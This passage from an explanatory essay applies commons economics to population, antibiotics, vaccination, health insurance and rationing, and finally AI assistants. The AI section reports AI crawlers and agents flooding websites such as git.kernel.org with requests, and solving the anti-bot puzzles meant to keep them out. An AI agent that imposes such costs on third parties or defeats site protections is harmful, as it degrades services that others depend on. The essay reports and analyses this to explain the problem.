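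Budolfson and colleagues studied how much warming a larger population would cause. They began with a simple formula. Let E₀ be today's annual emissions, d the rate at which emissions per person fall each year, and g the rate of population growth. As long as d is greater than g, all future emissions add up to

E₀/(d − g).

If emissions per person fall by 1.8% a year and the population shrinks by 0.2% a year, total future emissions will be 50 times today's annual emissions. If the population stays constant instead, they will be about 56 times. Past emissions amount to about 50 years at today's rate, so keeping the population stable would raise the all-time total by only 5% or 6%. Changes in birth rates take generations to affect the population much, and by then each person would emit much less.

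They then used a full climate and economic model to compare a shrinking population with one that stabilises above today's level. The two futures differ by billions of people in 2200 but by less than 0.1°C in temperature. The larger population also ends up richer per person, because the model assumes that more workers produce more ideas. This gain takes time because children cost money for decades before they contribute.

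The two estimates differ because they measure different things. Bohn and Stuart cap total emissions, so extra people cause no extra warming but leave a smaller share of emissions for each person, which makes everyone poorer. Budolfson and colleagues set no cap and assume that emissions per person keep falling. In both models, the cost of another birth becomes small once clean energy is cheap. The benefit from new ideas is much harder to measure than emissions, so that part of the result deserves more caution. The Musk Foundation, whose founder often warns about low birth rates, paid for some of the research.

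### The case that people now have too few children

Dean Spears and Michael Geruso reverse Hardin's argument in *After the Spike* (2025). They argue that a larger population has benefits for other people that parents have no reason to take into account, such as new ideas and costs shared among more taxpayers. If they are right, people could keep choosing small families even when everyone would be better off in a world with more children.

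A population can shrink fast. If couples have 1.5 children on average, each generation is about a quarter smaller than the one before, and after five generations there are fewer than a quarter as many births. Spears and Vyas (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, calculate that if fertility never returns to replacement, the world will have had more than 2 billion people for only about 400 years, and four-fifths of all human births will already have happened. Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, add that a small population might die out in a disaster that a larger one could survive.

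Kuruc (2026), in *Low Fertility and Population Decline*, finds little evidence that a smaller population would raise living standards much by leaving more resources for each person, as some people hope, because natural resources limit living standards less than they used to. He also points out that a smaller economy would have to spend a larger share of its income on projects with high fixed costs, such as carbon capture.

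Other economists doubt that the harm from low fertility is large. Weil (2026), in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, estimates that the effect on Americans would be negative but small and slow to arrive. Returning to replacement level would first lower living standards for several decades. Dettling and Pardue (2026), in *Low Fertility and Fiscal Sustainability*, find that US government debt stays on an unsustainable path even if fertility returns to replacement level immediately. Nater (2026), in *Experts*, an article for a group that campaigns for smaller populations, describes demographers and economists who think low fertility may bring economic benefits.

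These replies mostly concern living standards over the next few decades, while Spears and Geruso also worry about the next few centuries. Both sides could be right, because a slow decline might be comfortable for people alive now and still cause a serious loss if it never stops. How serious depends partly on whether it is a loss when people who might have lived are never born, and economics cannot settle that question.

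*After the Spike* also has a practical difficulty. *The Depopulation Panic*, a critique of the book, points out that a person can want a stable world population without finding it in their own interest to have a child. By the test for social dilemmas, this is a problem of incentives rather than trust, since few couples would have a third child just because they were sure others would.

Governments have tried to change the incentives, with modest results. Geruso and Spears note that payments to parents can raise births sharply in a given year without much changing how many children women have over their lifetimes, presumably because many parents have the same children earlier. Budolfson and colleagues cite estimates that a payment worth 10% of a household's annual income raises births by about 4% at most. Births would have to rise by about 12% to stop even a gentle population decline of 0.2%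 a year.

### Why the pasture was a poor guide

In the herder model, an extra animal benefits its owner until the pasture is badly overcrowded. Parents pay much of the cost of a child themselves, so children are less like the extra animal than Hardin assumed. Bohn and Stuart put the cost to parents at about $13,000 a year in the United States, nearly half of it in time they could have spent working. Most couples therefore stop at a small number, even though others bear part of the cost. An externality distorts people's choices but does not necessarily lead them to ruin the resource.

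Hardin was right that parents can pass some costs to other people. But he inferred from this that the population would keep growing, without asking how many children people would want as their lives changed. He also counted the costs to others but not the benefits. Spears and Geruso could make a similar mistake if they counted mainly the benefits, so the estimates of emissions and near-term costs matter to their case.

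Nobody has a reliable total for the effects of a birth on other people. Bohn and Stuart considered only emissions, and warned that adding up all the effects would be a substantial task. The total would also differ between a country with generous pensions and clean power and one with neither. Until someone works it out, the existence of an externality is weak support for taxing or subsidising births, and no support for the kind of force that China and India used.

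## Healthcare: antibiotics, vaccination and shared capacity

Unlike parents, who pay much of the cost of raising a child, an insured patient pays little of the cost of a treatment, and the doctor who orders it usually pays nothing. Howard Hiatt, dean of the Harvard School of Public Health, thought this made medicine much like Hardin's pasture. In *Protecting the Medical Commons* (1975), he argued that a society can devote only so much to healthcare, so doctors who do everything they can for the patient in front of them may exhaust the resources all patients share. American health spending was growing fast at the time, rising from 4.4% of the federal budget in 1965 to 11.3% in 1973, according to *From jurisdiction to veridiction*, a history of vaccine policy.

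Some of the practices Hiatt worried about, such as expensive treatments that help the people who get them, put patients' interests in conflict. Others, such as operations that help nobody, are waste, and patients lose nothing when they end.

Besides money, patients share the effectiveness of antibiotics and the protection that comes from widespread vaccination. Antibiotics stop working as bacteria adapt to them, and a town stays free of measles only if enough people are vaccinated. Ntais and Talias (2026) point out in *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* that these problems are different games.

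### How antibiotic use spreads resistance

An antibiotic kills the bacteria that are vulnerable to it and leaves the resistant ones more room to multiply. This happens among harmless gut bacteria as well as those causing the illness, and resistant bacteria can then spread to other people. The effectiveness of antibiotics is therefore a common-pool resource. Suppose a course of tablets spares a patient £20 worth of discomfort, costs £5, and adds £30 to the future cost of resistance, spread over millions of people. The patient gains £15 by taking it, but society loses £15 overall.

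Experts disagree about how well the comparison with a pasture fits. In *Antibiotic Use as a Tragedy of the Commons*, a survey of 1,530 people, nearly half of the infectious disease experts thought antibiotic use typically ends in a tragedy of the commons. Mathematical models, however, have rarely produced one. A likely reason is that antibiotics also help people who don't take them, because curing a contagious patient protects everyone that patient would have infected. And a drug that saves a life may well be worth its contribution to resistance.

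Restraint with antibiotics makes most sense for mild infections that clear up without treatment. Colds are different because viruses cause them, so an antibiotic does the patient no good and may cause diarrhoea. A doctor who prescribes one for a cold is usually unsure of the diagnosis, worried about a lawsuit or facing a patient who expects a prescription. A quick, reliable test would help both the patient and the public.

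Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimate that antibiotic resistance killed 1.14 million people in 2021, counting those who would have survived if ordinary drugs had worked on their infections. The figure is 4.71 million if it includes everyone with a resistant infection who would have survived without any infection. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among young children but rose by more than 80% among people over 70. The researchers expect deaths on the first measure to reach 1.91 million a year by 2050.

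The World Health Organization found that one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in its surveillance system in 2023 was resistant to standard antibiotics. Resistance had risen since 2018 in more than 40% of the drug-bacterium combinations it tracks. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* warns against comparing regions too closely, because 48% of countries sent no data that year and about half of the rest lacked systems that could produce reliable figures.

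Too little treatment also kills people. Naghavi and colleagues calculate that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, while new drugs against one major group of bacteria could prevent 11.1 million. A policy that made antibiotics scarcer everywhere could therefore do great harm. *Antibiotic resistance as a tragedy of the commons* argues for a tax on antibiotic use. As *Developing an Ethical Evaluation Framework for Coercive Antimicrobial Stewardship Policies* describes it, the tax would apply in rich countries to mild infections that clear up by themselves, which avoids most of that harm.

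### What letters to doctors achieved

In September 2014, England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to 3,227 family doctors whose practices were among the heaviest prescribers of antibiotics in their area. She told them that 80% of local practices prescribed less, and suggested alternatives such as a delayed prescription. *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics* (Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues, 2016) reports the effect of the letter, which went to practices chosen at random from 1,581 similar ones. Over the next six months these practices prescribed 127.0 antibiotic items per 1,000 people, compared with 131.3 in the practices that got no letter, a reduction of 3.3%, or about 73,000 items. The researchers also tested posters and leaflets that warned patients about resistance, which had no effect.

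A trial with 4,879 family doctors in Ontario had a similar result. Letters that compared doctors with their peers reduced prescribing to older patients by 5%. The letters cost C$5.50 per doctor. In *Mailed Audit and Feedback for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, Masucci, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) estimate that each dollar returned C$8.82, with a wide range of uncertainty. They counted savings on drugs and side effects but not the shared benefit of slower resistance, so the letters probably save more than they cost even without that benefit. They found no sign that patients were harmed by missing an antibiotic they needed, though that estimate was very imprecise.

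The letters don't always reduce prescribing. In *Provision of social norms feedback to general practices*, researchers wrote to English practices whose prescribing had risen by more than 4% a year for two years, and told them that 80% of practices had reduced or stabilised theirs. Prescribing did not fall. Many of these practices were not especially heavy prescribers, so they may not have thought the comparison applied to them.

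A letter barely changes a doctor's incentives, so the successful trials suggest that many doctors care how they compare with their colleagues. But Masucci and colleagues cite estimates that at least a quarter of family doctors' antibiotic prescriptions are unnecessary, so a 5% cut in prescriptions removes at most a fifth of the unnecessary ones.

### Paying for drugs that doctors should rarely use

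Doctors should keep a new antibiotic in reserve for infections that older drugs can't treat, but this limits the income of a company that earns money on each course it sells. Suppose the company needs £100 million a year to recover its costs, and 5,000 patients a year should get the drug. At £1,000 a course, it earns £5 million. It could charge £20,000, but hospitals might then give older drugs to patients who need the new one. Or it could keep the price at £1,000 and persuade doctors to prescribe 100,000 courses, which would speed up resistance. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy less than a year later.

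A subscription pays a drug company for making an antibiotic available, no matter how much of it doctors use, so the company gains nothing by promoting extra use. In 2022, the health service in England began paying up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics on these terms. But a subscription gives doctors no new reason to prescribe less, so hospitals still need rules about who gets the drug.

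One country's subscription may be too small to pay for a drug's development, and other countries can free-ride on it. Bacteria will also eventually adapt to the new drug. One advantage of the commons comparison, according to *Ethics and antibiotic resistance*, is that it helps people see why new drugs alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

### How many people need a vaccine

Vaccination protects other people as well as the person who has it, so people are tempted to do too little of it. Let R₀ be the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune and people mix at random, each case infects only R₀(1 − p) others. The disease dies out if that number is below 1, which means

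p > 1 − 1/R₀.

This level of immunity is the herd immunity threshold. Measles usually has an R₀ of 12 to 18, so the threshold is 92% to 94%. Two doses of the vaccine protect about 97% of recipients, so roughly 95% to 97% of people need both doses. Even that coverage can be too low where unvaccinated families live close together or use the same schools.

Bauch and Earn (2004) asked whether vaccination would reach the threshold if parents cared only about their own child. Let r be the risk parents see in the vaccine divided by the risk they see in catching the disease. If r is 0.1, they think the vaccine is a tenth as dangerous as an infection. They vaccinate if r is smaller than the chance that an unvaccinated child will eventually catch the disease.

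That chance depends on what other parents do. For a disease to persist at a steady level, each case must infect exactly one other person on average. In the standard model, this happens when a share 1/R₀ of people go through life with neither the vaccine nor the disease. Unvaccinated people make up 1 − p of the population, so each of them catches the disease with probability

π = 1 − 1/(R₀(1 − p)).

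Parents keep vaccinating until π has fallen to r. Setting the two equal gives the coverage at which they stop:

p* = 1 − 1/(R₀(1 − r)).

This is below the threshold whenever r is above zero. The table assumes a perfect vaccine.

| Perceived risk of the vaccine relative to infection (r) | Coverage for measles (R₀ = 15) | Coverage for a less contagious disease (R₀ = 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, the herd immunity threshold | 93.3% | 80.0% |
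| 0.001 | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| 0.1 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 60.0% |
| 1 or more | 0% | 0% |

In this model, the gap between the threshold and actual coverage is also the share of people who eventually catch the disease. For measles, that share is one person in 15,000 if r is 0.001, but one in 15 if r is 0.5.

Selfishness alone does little to lower measles vaccination rates. In rich countries, measles kills one to three of every 1,000 people who catch it, while the vaccine causes a severe allergic reaction in about one of every million doses. Well-informed parents who cared only about their own children would therefore keep vaccination just below the herd immunity threshold, unless the cost or trouble of getting the vaccine put them off. *Ebola could be eradicated through voluntary vaccination* reaches a similarly optimistic conclusion about Ebola. In *Group interest versus self-interest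 in smallpox vaccination policy*, Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003) were less hopeful about voluntary vaccination to protect against a bioterrorist smallpox attack. The smallpox vaccine has more serious side effects, and nobody now catches smallpox naturally.

### Why vaccine scares do lasting damage

Bauch and Earn conclude that a rise in a vaccine's perceived risk tends to reduce uptake most for very contagious diseases, such as measles and whooping cough. In their formula, this holds for a scare severe enough to make the vaccine seem as dangerous as the disease, because coverage falls to zero and starts higher for very contagious diseases. A milder scare reduces coverage more for less contagious diseases. If r, the vaccine's perceived risk relative to the disease's, rises from 0.1 to 0.5, coverage falls by 6 percentage points for measles and by 18 for the less contagious disease, which an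 unvaccinated child has a better chance of escaping.

They also find that coverage is hard to restore, even when most of the fear of the vaccine has gone. Each family that resumes vaccinating makes the disease rarer, so the remaining families have less reason to fear it. With an R₀ of 15, an unvaccinated child has a two in three chance of catching measles when coverage is 80%, but only a one in six chance when it is 92%. In England, uptake of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04, after a fraudulent study linked it to autism. Uptake took about another decade to recover.

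### Whether people vaccinate for others

In an online experiment, Cornelia Betsch and colleagues found that explaining herd immunity made people more willing to vaccinate, especially in Western countries (*On the benefits of explaining herd immunity in vaccine decisions*, 2017). The participants' choices were hypothetical. If people decided selfishly, the explanation would have had the opposite effect, because a selfish parent who is sure that everyone else will vaccinate has less reason to do so.

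According to Yale Scientific, a study by Eunha Shim also found that altruism influences vaccination decisions, and Shim concluded that appealing to it can bring uptake closer to the best level for everyone. Hardin's warning about conscience applies less to vaccination than to a shared pasture, because a family that vaccinates for the sake of others also protects its own child and gives up very little.

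Ntais and Talias find evidence of free-riding in the research too, but trust, misinformation, social norms and perceived risk also affect whether people get vaccinated. A parent who thinks a vaccine causes autism is not free-riding, and neither is one who can't get to a clinic. Fines would do little to change the first parent's mind and would be unfair to the second. Mandates are easier to defend where the disease is dangerous, the vaccine is easy to get and people with medical reasons can refuse it.

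### What happens when care is free

Insurance works like Lloyd's shared purse, but with far more owners. In a pool of 1,000 people, a scan that costs £100 adds 10 pence to each member's premium. If the scan is worth £20 to the patient, the patient gains £19.90 and the other members pay £99.90 between them.

Between 1971 and 1982, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested how much difference this makes. They randomly assigned more than 7,700 people to insurance plans that either provided free care or charged them 25%, 50% or 95% of each bill up to a yearly limit. *The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) reports that people who paid 25% spent a fifth less on healthcare than those with free care, and people who paid 95% spent about 30% less. Spending less did not make most of them less healthy.

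But having to pay reduced the share of adults who got treatment by about a third, whether or not the treatment was likely to help. In a given year, 28% of adults with free care were treated for an acute condition that medicine treats very effectively, compared with 19% of those who had to pay. For conditions that treatment rarely helps, the figures were 11% and 7%. The poorest and sickest people did worse on 4 of the 30 conditions measured when they had to pay. Free care controlled high blood pressure better among poor patients, enough to reduce deaths among people with that condition by an estimated 10%.

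Later evidence is more worrying. New members of Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, got a drug budget that depended on their month of birth, and paid much more themselves once they had used it up. *The Health Costs of Cost Sharing* (Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer, 2024) found that people with smaller budgets took fewer drugs, and that a budget $100 a month smaller raised the death rate by 13.9%, or about 1.6 extra deaths a month for every 10,000 people. Charges reduce overuse, but they rely on patients to know which drugs they can safely stop taking.

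Insurance can also fail because healthy people leave. Suppose someone expects medical bills of £500 a year and values the protection at another £200. They will leave a pool that charges £1,000, unless leaving costs them more than £300. As healthy people leave, the average cost of covering those who remain rises, and so does the premium, which drives out more people. The remedy is to make people join or to subsidise their premiums, but neither reduces overuse.

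### How budgets, queues and guidelines ration care

In the RAND experiment, charging patients affected whether they went to a doctor much more than it affected the care they received once there. Mechanic (1980), in *Rationing of Medical Care and the Preservation of Clinical Judgment*, contrasts such charges with rules aimed at doctors. A fixed budget limits what doctors can spend but lets them decide which patients need care most, while more detailed rules interfere more with their judgment.

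A budget can create a new commons if it covers many doctors who are paid for each service. *Managing finite resources* (Squires, 1996) introduces an analysis of this problem in Canada, where governments capped doctors' total billings and recovered any excess. If 100 doctors each bill $125,000 under a $10 million cap, each receives $100,000. A doctor who bills another $10,000 gains about $7,900, all of it taken from the other 99 doctors' pay. If all 100 do the same, they do more work for the same $100,000 each.

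Queues ration care where it is free but beds or surgeons are scarce. A hospital can move urgent cases to the front, and money doesn't decide who goes first. But patients may get worse while they wait, and keeping a bed empty for emergencies makes everyone else wait longer. When an intensive care unit has only one bed left, the doctor has to choose between patients. Keeping someone there for an extra day of observation may help that person slightly but shut out someone who would die without the bed.

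Guidelines settle some of these choices in advance. For about two decades, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence generally approved new treatments that cost up to £20,000–30,000 for each extra year of healthy life. In December 2025, the British government agreed to raise the range to £25,000–35,000. The health economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the health service's other spending produced an extra healthy year for about £13,000. On that estimate, a treatment that costs £30,000 per healthy year takes away more than two healthy years elsewhere for each one it adds. Patients who need the new drug can campaign for it, but the patients who lose care as a result are hard to identify.

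### May a doctor give a patient less than the best?

Hiatt thought that society should set the limits on care with doctors' advice, and that within those limits doctors should do everything they can for their patients rather than hold back treatment to protect the commons. The physician Norman Levinsky took a stricter view in *The Doctor's Master* (1984), arguing that doctors must ignore costs altogether when they treat someone. Sick people usually can't judge a treatment for themselves, so they need to trust that a doctor who advises against it is thinking of them. Doctors who weigh each patient against everybody else may also favour patients who are articulate or resemble them.

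The philosopher Norman Daniels added another objection in 1986. A British doctor who refused a patient an expensive treatment could say the money would help other patients covered by the same fixed budget. An American doctor often could not say this, because the savings might go to an insurer's profits, and patients have much less reason to accept a sacrifice that doesn't help other patients.

Peter Ubel, also a physician, argued in *Pricing Life* (2000) that doctors should sometimes ration care at the bedside. No rulebook can cover every combination of illnesses, and doctors already ration their time whenever they end one appointment to start the next. Ubel thought it acceptable for a doctor to skip a test that costs thousands of pounds and is very unlikely to help. Antibiotics also make a strict patient-first rule hard to defend. *Do We Need to Put Society First?* points out that even appropriate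 antibiotic use, which helps the patient, can harm others by favouring resistant strains.

Some of the conflict is only apparent, because unnecessary care can hurt the person who gets it, as when a needless scan leads to a needless operation. *Doctors as Resource Stewards?*, a study of doctors who were asked to consider costs, suggests that describing overuse as a possible harm to the patient appeals to their professionalism. This framing won't help with a cancer drug that works but is very expensive.

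For cases like that, the usual compromise is to have someone other than the treating doctor set the rules. A public body decides which treatments the budget covers, and the doctor does the best for each patient within those limits. This keeps the doctor's loyalty to the patient clear, and similar patients get similar treatment. During the Covid pandemic, many American hospitals planned to have a separate triage officer or committee allocate ventilators, so that no doctor would have to take one from their own patient.

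People who lose under such a rule may still ask why they should accept it. Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed that those who set limits should publish their reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people can accept as relevant, hear appeals, and have someone enforce these conditions. Patients can then challenge a decision and expose a bad argument, although the conditions don't determine how to weigh a young patient against an old one.

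Doctors can also undermine the rules. In a survey of American doctors that Matthew Wynia and colleagues published in 2000, 39% admitted that in the past year they had at least sometimes exaggerated a patient's condition, changed a diagnosis on a bill or reported symptoms the patient didn't have, to get an insurer to pay. Each of them may have been helping a patient who deserved it, but other members of the insurance pool paid for it. Checking records more closely would catch some of this. A quick appeal would give doctors an honest way to ask for an exception and less excuse for lying.

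## How AI that serves each user well can leave all users worse off

A doctor who exaggerates a diagnosis to make an insurer pay helps one patient at a time, but an AI assistant can do similar small favours for millions of people in a day. Most assistants run on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous number of examples to produce text. Many are also AI agents, which take actions for their users, such as searching websites or filling in forms. Each action can be exactly what the user wanted and do almost no harm to anyone else, but these small harms can add up.

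*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Many assistants share an online service that slows down for everybody when too many requests arrive. Each assistant can take as much as its user would like, or hold back to keep the service fast. The assistants are anonymous and cannot negotiate. The incentive is the one Lloyd described in 1833, but AI makes taking much easier and lets many more people do it.

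### When a request costs almost nothing

Someone choosing a camera might open three or four web pages. An agent doing the same job can send thousands of requests, as the trade news site PPC Land points out, because each one costs the sender next to nothing and reading more pages improves the answer, but the websites pay to serve every page.

In Gordon's fishery equations, when nobody can limit fishing, boats keep arriving until they earn no surplus. In the earlier example, that left a quarter of the fish. If the cost of running a boat then halves, the amount of fishing more than doubles, from 3/(bc) to 7/(bc), but the catch grows by only a sixth. The fish fall to an eighth of their original number, and the boats still earn no surplus.

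The website git.kernel.org publishes the code of the Linux operating system and a record of every change to it. The site now gets about 6 million requests a day for pages that each show one change. Ryabitsev (2026) estimates in *Creepy crawlies* that only about 2% of the site's traffic is legitimate. The rest comes from crawlers, programs that copy websites automatically, in this case to collect material for training AI models. At any moment, 14 to 16 of the site's 90 processor cores do nothing but prepare pages for the crawlers.

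Much of this work is pointless, because anyone can download the whole history at once. The crawlers instead request about 1.5 million changes page by page, then do the same for each of 922 near-identical copies of the code. Ryabitsev calls this the stupidest possible method. It makes more sense given that the crawlers' owners don't pay for the site's processors.

The people who run the site tried something close to Pigou's tax. Before showing a page, they made each visitor's computer solve a small mathematical puzzle. This is a minor nuisance for a person, but a program that requests millions of pages needs a lot of computing power to solve all the puzzles. The crawlers stopped for a few months and then started solving them. A harder puzzle kept them out for a few more months. A third of the requests now get through, while a phone needs several seconds to solve the puzzle and gets uncomfortably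 warm. Unlike a tax, the puzzle raises no money for more servers.

Small institutions have had worse trouble. For *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, Weinberg surveyed libraries, museums and archives in April 2025. Of the 43 that answered, 39 had seen a recent rise in traffic, and 27 of those blamed crawlers that collect AI training data. Some noticed the rise only when their collections went offline. Institutions with problems were probably more likely to answer, so we can't tell from the survey how common this is. Crawler traffic is also more expensive to serve than human traffic, because people mostly read the same popular pages, which a site can store ready to send, while crawlers read everything. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, concluded that bots caused 65% of its most expensive traffic.

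Companies that build AI run most of these crawlers, so the crawlers are only indirect evidence about assistants. But Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, found that automated visits prompted by someone asking a chatbot a question rose more than 15-fold during 2025. Search Engine Journal notes that these visits fell over the summer, when students were on holiday.

AI crawlers other than Google's made only 4.2% of the page requests that Cloudflare counted, so the web is not close to collapse. Crawlers mainly strain sites with many pages and little money. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026), by the owner of a small database of charitable donors, counts 214 bot page loads for every human one.

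### More papers than volunteers can check

Scientists post papers on the website arXiv before other researchers have reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is suitable, and their time is a common-pool resource, because an hour spent on one paper is unavailable for the others. The number of papers one person could write used to have a practical limit, and moderators could deal individually with the few people who far exceeded it. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that AI has made it unclear what that limit is now.

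Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They nearly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363, and generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns to submit, because it doesn't apply to a paper's other authors. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions reached another record in October, at 42,152 papers. But October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, and nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the limit.

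AI can also increase the number of people taking from a resource, by helping those who previously could not have written a paper or built a crawler. In the herder model, going from 10 herders to 100 cuts the share of the pasture's value that survives from 33% to 4%. Submissions to academic conferences are growing rapidly. Hiemstra (2026) put the number for the next International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, at 60,000, and shared another researcher's post saying that this was more than in all its previous years combined.

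### Decisions that nobody approves one by one

A herder has to buy each animal and can see the grass getting thinner, but a user who asks an assistant to find a camera sees only the answer. If the search took 1,000 page requests and the user spent five seconds approving each one, approval would take about 83 minutes, and the assistant would hardly be worth having. Willis and colleagues therefore think users can realistically oversee only the general policy their assistant follows.

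This makes an assistant's default behaviour very important. A person browsing a website might stop after the fourth page without thinking about it, out of boredom, tiredness or politeness. When an assistant does the browsing, some of that restraint is lost unless a developer builds it in, and few users will think to ask their assistant to load fewer pages from small websites.

Speed also makes it harder to catch offenders. The irrigators Ostrom studied in Valencia could see who was opening a gate out of turn. Many of the crawlers on git.kernel.org send their requests through millions of home and mobile internet connections. Each address makes four or five requests and then never appears again, so by the time the site's managers have identified it, blocking it has no effect.

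### Contests in which extra effort cancels out

Somebody who writes a better job application pushes other applicants down the employer's list without using up any jobs. This contest for rank wastes effort in a different way from overfishing, where a boat that takes more fish leaves fewer in the sea.

Suppose ten people compete for a job worth 1,000 to each of them, and each person's chance of getting it equals their share of the total work that all ten put into their applications. Effort is measured in the same units as the job's value, and one unit of effort produces one unit of work. If one person does x units of work and the others do Y in total, that person's average gain is 1,000x/(x + Y) − x. In equilibrium, each person puts in 90 units of effort for a one in ten chance of the job, which leaves an average gain of 10. Now suppose AI lets everyone do ten times as much work with the same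 effort. In the new equilibrium, each applicant does ten times as much work, still puts in 90 units of effort and still has a one in ten chance. The applicants are no better off, although any one of them who gave up AI while the others kept it would do worse.

More capacity can relieve depletion, since a second pasture would feed more cattle. It doesn't help applicants competing for jobs, because hiring more people to read applications doesn't create more jobs. Limiting effort works better. If all ten applicants agreed to do half as much, each would save 45 and have the same chance as before.

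Real job applications combine the two problems, because employers have limited time to read them. LinkedIn's chief executive said in September 2026 that job seekers were sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026) reports that hiring is taking longer even though applying is quicker. A weak job market could cause both the extra applications and the slower hiring, even without AI.

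Better evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs such as building a website. In April 2023 the site gave some of its paying members a button that wrote a cover letter for the job. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines more than 5 million applications from before and after the change. Access to the button made letters fit the job better and seemed to raise a worker's chance of hearing back by about 5%, though that result was not robust. But the link between a well-fitted letter and a reply fell by 52%. Employers paid more attention to workers' records on the site, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started. The paper found no change in the total number of people hired or in their pay, as one would expect when workers compete for the same jobs.

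Some of the effort in a contest is useful, however. Before AI, employers could learn something about a worker from a carefully written letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from the same site to estimate what happens if letters stop carrying any information. In their model, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. So as good letters become common, they deplete employers' ability to tell applicants apart.

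### When everyone takes the same advice

People who ask copies of one AI model for advice often get much the same answer, while people who ask different friends get different answers. Even different models can be surprisingly alike. When Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models many times for a metaphor about time in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), most of the answers compared it to a river or a weaver.

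Similar answers from AI assistants can overcrowd a resource, for instance if they all recommend the same quiet beach. They can also make a group worse at noticing its mistakes. Suppose 11 committee members each judge a question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of them will be right about 99% of the time. If they all get access to a model that is right 90% of the time, each member is more accurate following the model than relying on their own judgement. But if they all follow it, the committee is right only 90% of the time. An independent opinion is a public good here, because it helps the whole committee while the member who offers it gives up some accuracy.

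Science may already be losing variety in this way. Qianyue Hao and colleagues examined about 41 million research papers for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to take up AI, so AI probably doesn't explain all of their success. The narrowing may simply reflect that AI works best on problems with plenty of data. Even so, everyone loses when scientists neglect other topics because they can each gain more by working on a popular one with plenty of data.

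### One model that chooses for many herders

Copies of an AI model that choose alike could also greatly benefit a commons. If one model managed all ten herds and cared about their combined income, it would keep 55 animals in total and end the tragedy. If it managed fewer than ten herds, whether this worked would depend on how the other herders responded.

Suppose the model acts for m of the ten herders and chooses the total herd that earns those m the most between them. It then counts as a single player. With the 10 − m herders who decide for themselves, there are 11 − m players, so the original solution applies with 11 − m in place of n. Each player keeps 110/(12 − m) animals, each animal is worth the same number, and each player earns

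110²/(12 − m)².

An outsider keeps all of that. The model's users divide it among themselves, so each gets

110²/(m(12 − m)²).

| Herders who use the model | Each user earns | Each outsider earns | Total worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 60.5 | 121 | 1,089 |
| 5 | 49 | 247 | 1,482 |
| 8 | 95 | 756 | 2,269 |
| 9 | 149 | 1,344 | 2,689 |
| 10 | 302.5 | – | 3,025 |

The pasture improves with each herder who starts using the model, but the users are worse off than they were without it until at least nine of the ten herders have joined. With five users, the model cuts their combined herd from 50 animals to about 16. The grass improves, so the five herders who don't use the model add nearly 29 animals between them. This offsets most of the users' reduction, and the benefit goes to the herders who didn't cut back.

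The economists Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds found the same effect in 1983 when they studied mergers between companies. In this kind of model, a merger that includes less than 80% of the companies always loses money for those that merge. The required share rises with the size of the group. Among 100 herders, there must be at least 92 users before the users gain, and among 1,000 there must be at least 970.

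In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach (2026) imagines 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten carry on and return with a catch. Bariach asks how many boats will turn back next time. In the herder model, 90 cooperating users out of 100 are just short of the number needed for cooperation to benefit them. Compared with what they would earn if everyone competed, each of the 90 would earn about 21% less, while each of the other ten would earn about 71 times as much.

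Even full coverage is fragile, because a herder who leaves the shared model while the other nine stay raises their payoff from 302.5 to 1,344. A rival assistant that promised to put its own user first would be easy to sell, and the promise would be true, at least for its first customer. The same difficulty keeps climate treaties small.

The result also depends on how the model serves its users. A model designed to do the best for its five users, and able to commit to a herd before the outsiders chose theirs, would not hold back at all. It would put 55 animals on the pasture, or 11 for each user, to discourage the outsiders from adding more. Its users would then earn about 101 each and the outsiders 84, and users and outsiders together would be slightly worse off than if nobody had used AI. Serving a large group of users therefore does not guarantee that a model will show restraint towards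 everyone else.

Competition between a few large models is more promising. If two models each act for five of the ten herders, the pasture has only two players. It keeps 89% of its best possible value, and every herder earns 269. Independent herders hurt the users in the table, and this case has none. So a market with two or three dominant assistants could protect a commons fairly well, provided that nearly everybody used one and each assistant acted for its users as a group.

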